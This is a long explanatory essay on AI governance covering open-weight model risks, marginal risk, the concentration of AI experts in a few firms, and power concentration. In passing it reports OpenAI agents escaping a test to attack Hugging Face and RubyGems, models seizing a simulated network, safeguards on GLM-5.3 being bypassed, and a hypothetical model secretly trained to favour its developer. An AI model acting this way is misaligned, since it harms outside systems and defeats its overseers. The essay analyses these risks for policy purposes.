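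One kind of black ball would be a weapon that anyone could make at home. Bostrom imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to need only household materials. Another kind would give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, so keeping technology in the hands of large organisations would not protect the world from every black ball. To protect against home-made weapons, Bostrom considered extremely effective policing, and described a world in which everyone wears a device that records what they do. He did not recommend this without reservation, because a government with that much information would itself be dangerous. He gave no probability that the urn contains a black ball. The absence of one so far is only weak evidence that none exists, because people have never been able to do as much as they can now.

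Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts applied a similar worry to AGI. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, asked when a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one. She thought this particularly likely under these conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends on better software more than on extra computing power.
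- The computing power that individuals can afford grows quickly, and existing methods lead more directly to unsafe AGI than to safe AGI.
- Organisations cannot keep their software secret for long, so nobody gets far ahead.

In 2026 only some of these conditions hold. Developing a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so individuals still cannot afford the computing power. But the leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart, which suggests that none keeps a useful method to itself for long. Bergal also expected knowledge to spread because machine-learning researchers had a strong habit of publishing. The leading American companies now publish much less, though open-weight models spread some of the same knowledge. Bergal added that even if someone built safe AGI first, it might not be able to protect people from unsafe versions that followed soon after.

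### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

In the late twentieth century, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet state ran biological weapons programmes with similar aims but very different sizes.

Aum was a large organisation. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including science graduates from good universities, and investigators put its assets at up to $1 billion. From 1990 its members tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but as far as anyone knows they killed nobody. Their chemical weapons, which cost perhaps $30 million, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 they killed at least thirteen more on the Tokyo subway and sent thousands to hospital.

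Aum had the money of a large organisation but little of the internal checking. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a study published in 2011. They found that the sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their own progress.

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that it had employed about 60,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $1 billion a year. By his estimate, it spent more in two weeks than Aum spent on chemical weapons altogether. Unlike the sect, it succeeded in making biological weapons, and it produced several agents in quantities meant for war.

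On 2 April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The wind was blowing away from most of the city, which had more than a million inhabitants. Alibek, who heard the story from colleagues, wrote that one shift had removed a safety filter and the next had started work without it, because nobody had recorded the change in the logbook. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

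The Soviet programme's size gave it specialised staff, decades of practice and protection from the police. The programme also kept so much dangerous material in one place that a single careless handover killed about three times as many people as Aum's two nerve-gas attacks. The comparison counts against Joy's claim only for the 1990s, when a rich group with thousands of members could not do what he feared individuals would soon manage. But it is one comparison, and bad management explains part of Aum's failure, so another group with the same money might have done better.

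The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one man did more harm than Aum's whole biological programme, but he could do so because a large organisation had trained and equipped him. People worry that AI could give those outside such laboratories some of the expertise that Ivins acquired at work.

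### How far open-weight models lag behind

How soon many people can get the abilities of the best AI models depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may also have had stronger closed models that they had not released.

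Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Closed models scored 157 in March and between 162 and 165 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, though some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

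The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that Mozilla's report on open models lists at least 64 specialised chips for serving it. A person at home has to use a smaller model or rent machines in a data centre, whose owner might notice what they are doing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier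 within a year. So for a lone user with one good chip, the lag is closer to a year than to three months.

Tests of closed models give some idea of what may spread next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, although the testers had not planted a route in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't prove that the models could break into a well-guarded company. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind closed ones, one with similar ability should arrive in the first half of 2027.

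### Why nobody can recall released weights

An open-weight model is a set of files. Once its developer publishes them, people download their own copies, which run without any connection to the developer. The owner of a closed model can replace it for everyone overnight, but if the developer of an open-weight model publishes a safer version, the people most likely to cause harm will keep the old one.

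Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training by adjusting the model's weights again. Bypassing the safeguards may take even less effort than that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

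When a model's danger is uncertain, developers have good reason to wait, because they can release a withheld model later but cannot undo a release. How long a mistaken release matters depends on the danger. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as people repair those flaws, but instructions for making a virus would go out of date much more slowly.

### Targeted limits or wide access

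In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials considered banning companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised a letter against such restrictions, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories. Google and OpenAI signed but Anthropic did not.

In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and he argued that restricting what American businesses download would not prevent that. He proposed three narrower measures: keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian states, stopping industrial-scale copying of models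 by training others on their outputs, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The testing rule is harder on open models than on closed ones. A company whose closed model fails a test can add a filter and try again, but users can remove a filter from an open-weight model. For the most capable models, a strict test could therefore work much like the ban that Amodei rejects. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that an agency for approving models would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

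Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on open-weight models, so they have as much commercial interest in the outcome as Anthropic does.

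The comparison between open-weight models and open-source software holds only in part. Andres Freund could trace the back door in XZ Utils because anyone could read the code. Nobody can read billions of parameters and see what a model will do, so researchers mostly have to learn by testing, though having the weights lets them run more kinds of test. Users of open-source software also want the repairs that other people make, whereas an attacker does not want to install a safeguard. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the stronger practical point that US rules penalising open weights would leave leadership in open models to other countries. American restrictions would not bind Moonshot or Zhipu, just as Google's caution over chatbots did not bind OpenAI.

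The best evidence for the signatories comes from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face's staff first asked a commercial closed model to help them respond, but its safeguards blocked them, so they turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. The danger came from a large organisation's own models, and the defenders needed a model that no company could switch off. Approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, would solve part of the problem, but a company under attack may not yet have approval.

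In *Plural AI* (2026), the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam makes a broader case for spreading AI. He compares it to the printing press rather than nuclear weapons, and recalls that Pope Alexander VI declared in 1501 that the Church had to control the presses because they could spread evil as well as good. Naam accepts that attacks on software will probably get worse in the near term because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders, but he expects defenders to win over a longer period if they have the tools. He also points out that many current attackers trick closed models into helping them.

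Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. A model that helped one person start a pandemic would not clearly meet that condition, because the model would not have acted by itself and the pandemic might kill two billion people without threatening extinction. That many deaths would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, so Bostrom and Naam could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it.

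### Marginal risk

Both camps can exaggerate by counting the wrong harm. The relevant harm for a decision about release is the marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to break into hospital computers each year and 30 succeed with the tools they have. If a new open-weight model raised that to 36, its marginal risk would be six break-ins a year, not 36. If an equally good model were already free to download, the new model's marginal risk would be close to zero. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models this way in 2024, and found that earlier research had not measured the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

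Tests by the evaluation company Vals, reported in WIRED and summarised in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, come close to measuring marginal risk in hacking. In two simulated break-ins, an OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek achieved 73 per cent. This suggests that the OpenAI model's marginal risk is small, although the gap was wider in the harder exercise, where it achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's. With $1,000, a criminal could make more than 300 attempts with DeepSeek's model and fewer than 60 with OpenAI's, so a slightly weaker model can add more harm because it is cheaper.

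In biology the marginal risk may be smaller, because knowledge is only part of what a weapon requires. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, mentions the objection that the practical barriers to making biological or nuclear weapons are far higher than the barriers to attacking software. Aum's failure supports this objection. It weakens as the other barriers fall, because an explanation is most useful to someone who already has everything else they need.

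Marginal risk can also mislead when developers assess it one release at a time. If ten successive models each raised the number of successful break-ins by 10%, 30 a year would become about 78, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they judged each damaged O-ring against the last one they had accepted. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, but developers could then fairly complain that they were being blamed for their rivals' releases.

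### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Marginal risk measures only what attackers gain. Defenders gain from new technology too, and the offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking easier than defending, or the reverse. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, argued that as both sides invest more, the balance may shift towards attackers at first and towards defenders later.

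Software flaws show how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share q of them, independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed, and on average there are

100 × q × (1 − q)

of these. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers have nine to use. At 50 per cent they have 25, at 90 per cent they are back to nine, and at 99 per cent they have about one. Giving both sides better tools therefore makes things worse until each finds half the flaws, and better after that, which fits Naam's forecast. But an attacker may need only one flaw. Even at 99 per cent, the chance that at least one remains is 63 per cent, so defenders have to be extraordinarily thorough or have other protection behind the software.

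Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied browser repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Published repairs help attackers until users receive them, and wide access to better models makes this delay more dangerous unless software companies shorten it.

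In October 2026, a run of serious flaws in widely used software became public, which was a hard test for people who favour open models. Some people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise. He still saw the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were fixing things. The calculation predicts a surge of discovered flaws in the middle of the process, but the same surge would appear at first if defenders were going to lose.

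Defenders cannot protect people from a new virus with anything as quick as a software update. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defending against one would take several years at best. Vaccine makers were exceptionally fast against Covid-19, but regulators approved the first widely used vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and giving half the world's people a first dose took most of another year. Giving everyone more AI would speed up the research, but manufacturing and vaccination would still take time. If even one cheap weapon has no workable defence, spreading the ability to build it is unsafe, however good the defences against other weapons are.

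The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and they had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. Five months is long enough to help people repair software, but too short to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. Someone can therefore agree with Naam about software and consistently oppose releasing the weights of a model that could help design a virus.

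## What follows when a few firms employ most of the experts

The people best able to judge whether a new AI model could help someone design a virus increasingly work for the companies that build the models. This concentration of expertise could change how fast the technology develops and how well outsiders can check it. It also gives a small group of employees unusual power over their employers.

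### How the companies gathered them

Universities produced most of the important machine-learning models until 2014. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable ones, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that a growing number of researchers were also leaving universities for technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Those who worked on deep learning, the method behind today's models, were much more likely than others to leave.

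Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Schneier and Sanders give an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers, with some of the most cited work, were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Even at that ratio, most of the younger group could stay in academia. If 1 in 2,000 of the veterans moved each year, for example, 1 in 20 of the younger group would.

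Schneier and Sanders add that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A professor on $200,000 a year would have to work for 1,250 years to earn that much. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes such pay to scarcity. An experienced technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but training a replacement still takes years.

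A company can also hire a start-up's best people without buying the start-up, in a deal known as a reverse acquihire. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, a young AI company, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived but stopped competing to build the most advanced models. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. Later that year Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire Noam Shazeer, who had left Google after it declined to release his chatbot. Deals like these can reduce the number of independent developers even though every company involved still legally exists.

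### Whether gathering the experts slows the work

A large firm may pay an inventor well but use the inventor's ideas less than a new firm would. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) model this in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* by applying Arrow's replacement effect to hiring.

Suppose an established firm earns $100 million from its product. An inventor has an idea for a better version that would earn $120 million and cost $50 million to develop. A newcomer that employed the inventor would make $70 million and drive the old product off the market. The established firm would gain only $20 million from the improvement, so it would not spend $50 million to develop it. But it can outbid the newcomer for the inventor, because it would lose $100 million if the newcomer hired the inventor, while the newcomer would make only $70 million. If both sides bargain equally well, the inventor joins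 the established firm for $85 million, the firm keeps $15 million, and nobody develops the idea.

Akcigit and Goldschlag tested the model's predictions on about 760,000 American inventors by linking patents to the Census Bureau's job records for 2000 to 2016. They compared inventors hired by established firms (at least 21 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) with inventors hired by young firms (less than six years old). Because the two groups might have differed from the start, they paired each inventor hired by a young firm with one of about the same age whom an established firm had hired in the same quarter and sector, and who had similar patents or earnings over the previous four years.

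| After the hire | Inventors at established firms, compared with their pairs at young firms |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications | 6% lower |
| Citations to their patents | 11.9% lower |
| Share of their own citations that went to their employer's patents | 37.7% higher |

Inventors in both groups applied for fewer patents after changing jobs. The drop was larger for those who joined an established firm, and the 6 per cent is the difference between the two drops. The extra citations to the employer's own patents suggest more work that extends what the firm already had.

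The effect on the whole economy looks modest. Between 2000 and 2016 the share of inventors at established firms rose from 49 to 57 per cent, while the share at young firms fell from 14 to 7.5 per cent. Akcigit and Goldschlag estimated that this shift, on its own, would raise patent applications by 0.6 per cent and cut citations by 5.3 per cent. They say that their estimates are not causal. They found the pattern their model predicts, but they could not observe firms shelving ideas, and their comparison covers hires only up to 2012.

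AI companies fit the study's categories poorly. Google, Microsoft and Meta are established firms by its definition, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, still counts as young, and OpenAI falls in between. Akcigit and Goldschlag found in earlier work that large young firms had the highest-impact patents, and Anthropic and OpenAI are more like such firms than like Xerox. An expert's work may therefore slow down at Google but speed up at Anthropic.

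*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that company papers had consistently had more impact than university papers over a decade. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Both findings can be true, because companies hire people who were already influential, and the 2023 study notes that movers' citations rise at first. All of this research counts published work, and the leading companies now publish much less, so someone at OpenAI who seems to have stopped producing new ideas may only have stopped publishing them.

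Even when firms shelve ideas, this is a poor substitute for caution. The firm in the model drops an idea because it has an old product to protect and the new one isn't worth the cost, so it would drop a safer design as readily as a dangerous one.

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander speculated that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under leaders who cared about safety, who could then check their work at leisure instead of racing. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, supports the guess, according to a LessWrong *Book review*. Mallaby writes that Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work on safe superintelligence, and that people sometimes likened the idea to the Manhattan Project.

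The plan could work only if almost everyone who could lead a rival project joined and then stayed. If there were 100 such people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of starting a competitor, the chance that none of them would do so within three years would be only about 5 per cent. Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans and then helped to found OpenAI, which Hassabis regarded as a betrayal.

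Money was a second weakness. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, largely because they could not raise enough to continue alone, and then had to deal with an owner with its own priorities. Mallaby thinks the final blow was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in a hurry because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. By then Google could not hope to set the pace by itself, however many of the best researchers it employed.

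### Who is left to check the companies

Schneier and Sanders worry that as experts leave universities, there will also be fewer independent critics. A professor can dispute a company's claims without contradicting an employer. If fewer than 500 people could check a proof of alignment, as the commenter on Forethought's essay said, and the companies employed nine in ten of them, fewer than 50 would be left to check it for everyone else.

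Schneier and Sanders want universities to raise the pay of students and junior researchers and defend academic freedom, rather than join the bidding for stars. They cite research finding that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. But Meta's offer would still be worth $200 million after a 20 per cent cut, so the freedom to publish will probably keep more junior researchers than stars in universities.

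Insiders may make better critics because they work with the systems every day and see them before anyone else does. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

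Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Few outsiders could have said these things with the same authority.

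The reaction among Coxon's colleagues is evidence for both sides, because it suggests that insiders had understood the danger but many had discussed it only with each other. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon had "[taken] the group chat public".

Experts at these firms have reasons to stay quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Few people would do the same, and the dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 probably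 made some of those who remained more careful about what they said.

A company can also delay publishing its researchers' findings without punishing anyone. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes companies keeping safety work internal under long embargoes. It accepts this for results that could help attackers, but calls for better ways to tell those results apart from work that companies are hoarding.

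Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR because he wanted to inform the public from outside the company. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports his warning that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. On the day Benton published his reasons, researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a widely used store of shared software, in May. He wants companies to report such incidents and near misses, disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, and let independent assessors confirm that they meet minimum standards.

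An insider's warning is more credible when an outsider can test it. Hubinger's statement that present models posed little risk would have been hard to accept on his word alone, since he works for the company that sells them. METR's reviewers had looked at part of the evidence and broadly agreed, though for less comforting reasons. That check needed skilled people both inside and outside the company.

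### What scarce staff can force a company to do

Employees whom a company cannot easily replace can threaten to stop working as well as warn of risks. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

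The same power can defeat a company's overseers, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to put its mission of AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying, without giving details, that he had not been consistently candid with it. The chairman, Greg Brockman, lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company the same day.

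Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced over the weekend that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal the previous Friday and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

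The board kept all its formal powers and appointed a chief executive twice that weekend, but it could not make anyone work for the person it appointed. If the staff had left, OpenAI would have kept its model weights but lost the people who could improve them, while Microsoft already had a licence to much of the technology and the data centres to run it. The employees wrote that a board member had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That may have been true, but doing so would have moved almost the whole project to a large company with no such mission.

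Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was gone. An employee could sincerely believe that removing him was bad for the world and also stand to lose a lot of money from it.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, the staff overruled the board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive, and most did so without knowing its reasons.

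A threat to leave works only if a large share of the staff makes it and they have somewhere else to go. Individual safety researchers rarely have this leverage. The Brookings essay concedes that a single employee probably cannot stop the release of a model, since the leaders control the budget and can replace people who resign.

After Coxon's resignation, staff tried to use their collective influence to push for caution. Some urged executives to pause until the technology had proper safeguards, The Irish Times reported. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, and Amodei published an essay saying companies had to slow the pace. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported it. Staff pressure was one of several causes of this shift, and the results so far, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in November, fall well short of the pause some employees wanted.

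Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers already worry about losing bargaining power as AI automates more of the work of building AI. If they are right, the companies will depend least on their staff when the systems are most capable, and a walkout like the one in 2023 would be a much smaller threat.

### How people carry methods to rivals

Experts who work for a few firms can still leave and found new ones. In 1957 eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor and founded Fairchild, whose staff later founded many of the firms that made Silicon Valley. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. California, where most of these companies are, makes such moves easier by refusing to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

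Lilian Weng's career shows how quickly people can move between firms. She led safety research at OpenAI, then co-founded Thinking Machines with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In the summer of 2026 she announced that she was leaving, partly for her health, and days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. Axios counted her as the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. A month before her move, Shazeer had left Google again, this time for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, had left Google for Anthropic.

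Suppose 500 people at a company know an important training method, a tenth of them leave each year, and half of those join rivals. Then 25 people a year take the method to a competitor, or about one every two weeks. They need not steal anything, because knowing which approach worked saves a rival from trying the ones that failed. (Some companies accuse each other of worse. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing it for allegedly extracting confidential information from people it was about to hire.)

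If the company told only 20 people about the method, the leak would fall to one person a year at the same rates, but only those 20 could notice that the method was dangerous. Companies face the same choice with every secret. Telling fewer people protects their lead, but it also means that most of the colleagues who might object don't know about it.

Movement between companies also benefits safety. Coxon could compare OpenAI, where he thought many people had not absorbed the stakes, with Anthropic, where he thought people had absorbed them but were racing anyway. Someone who had spent a whole career at one company could not have made that comparison.

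Leaks do more to help existing rivals keep up with each other than to create new ones. A founder can leave with knowledge but still has to raise billions of dollars for chips, and of OpenAI's three offshoots only Anthropic has clearly reached the frontier. Large companies also weaken new firms by hiring their staff. Meta recruited the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence in 2025, though several researchers it had hired at great expense soon left Meta. Concentrating experts in a few firms has therefore produced several closely matched developers, which is dangerous according to most race models, instead of the single careful project that Hassabis had in mind.

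### Leaving or staying

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

As a warning, Bengio wrote that for a long time he had played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time, because this let him continue work he loved. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe it. Researchers at frontier companies face the same temptation, and they also have far more money at stake.

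In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, whatever its staff believe. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

Alexander had set out the main argument for staying four years earlier. He said that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those that respond to criticism. If their staff complained and quit, companies that cared less would take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that thirty extra years of safety research might justify accepting a worse developer. He added that the companies' safety teams did good work and could study the newest models.

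The argument about the lead was stronger in 2022, when a few comparatively careful laboratories were ahead. The leading companies are now so close together that a mass departure from one would mostly benefit a similar one. Alexander's point about safety teams has held up better. METR's reviewers had to rely on what Anthropic chose to show them, while safety team employees usually see much more.

The effect of leaving depends on the job the person leaves. Coxon trained models, so his resignation slightly reduced the capacity to make them stronger. If only safety researchers followed Bengio's advice, the companies would develop new models about as fast as before, with fewer people testing them. Managers would also find it easier to fill the gaps with people who had no doubts, a practice the Brookings essay warns against.

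Experts are so scarce outside the companies that a few can make a large difference. If about three dozen people left the frontier companies to join the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office, the unit would double in size. They would have to accept far lower pay and ask for information they could once look up themselves.

Staff who stay could also organise. The Brookings essay suggests they elect a representative to the company's board, or form a council that executives must consult, as workers in some other countries do. One board seat may not be enough, though. Sutskever was both a senior researcher and a director at OpenAI in November 2023, and he still signed the letter against a decision he had voted for.

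## Whether a few developers would gain too much power

Limiting development to a few organisations raises the fear of power concentration, in which a small group gains control that the rest of society can no longer check. Having few developers can weaken the restraints on them, including their employees' ability to leave and do the same work elsewhere. OpenAI's staff could overrule their board in 2023 partly because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. If OpenAI had been the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, the staff would have had nowhere else to do that work, and the board could have waited for them to come back.

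### How merging developers concentrates power

The essay by Davidson and his co-authors considers what would happen if all Western AGI projects merged. The merged project would have the chips, staff and customers of several companies, so it would be richer than any of them. It would also lose its best-qualified critics. Forethought points out that rivals have the skill to find wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had a commercial reason to publish how easily they had bypassed the safeguards on GLM-5.3.

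Suppose a developer secretly trained its model to favour the developer's own interests, and each of its four rivals had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one rival would notice is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). If all five merged, only regulators, academics and customers would be left to notice, and few of them have the expertise.

Competition also pushes companies to sell their best products, since a firm that holds them back for long loses customers to its rivals. In early December 2026 anyone could download a model about three months behind the best one on sale. A monopoly could sell models three years out of date and keep the newest for itself without losing customers. Forethought thinks this matters more for AI than for most products, because future systems could give people abilities they have never had. Anyone stuck with much weaker systems would struggle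 to compete with the monopoly or investigate it.

The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. Forethought expects any American AGI project to work closely with the government, but a president has limited time and can get much more involved with one project than with six. The project would gain access to the state's money and legal powers, and the government would gain the strongest AI, so each would have less reason to restrain the other.

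Governments can already exert great power over a single company. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, Anthropic suspended access to its two newest models on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, following an American export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Claude Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. In the meantime, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If only one project had existed, the same order would have left them without any frontier model.

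Merging five companies into two would do less damage than merging the last two into a single project, since even one rival can expose wrongdoing and sell to the public. Government rules could also limit the harm, for example by letting many companies adapt the single project's models and compete to sell them. But the government or the project could later drop these rules, whereas a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive.

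### From one project to a seizure of power

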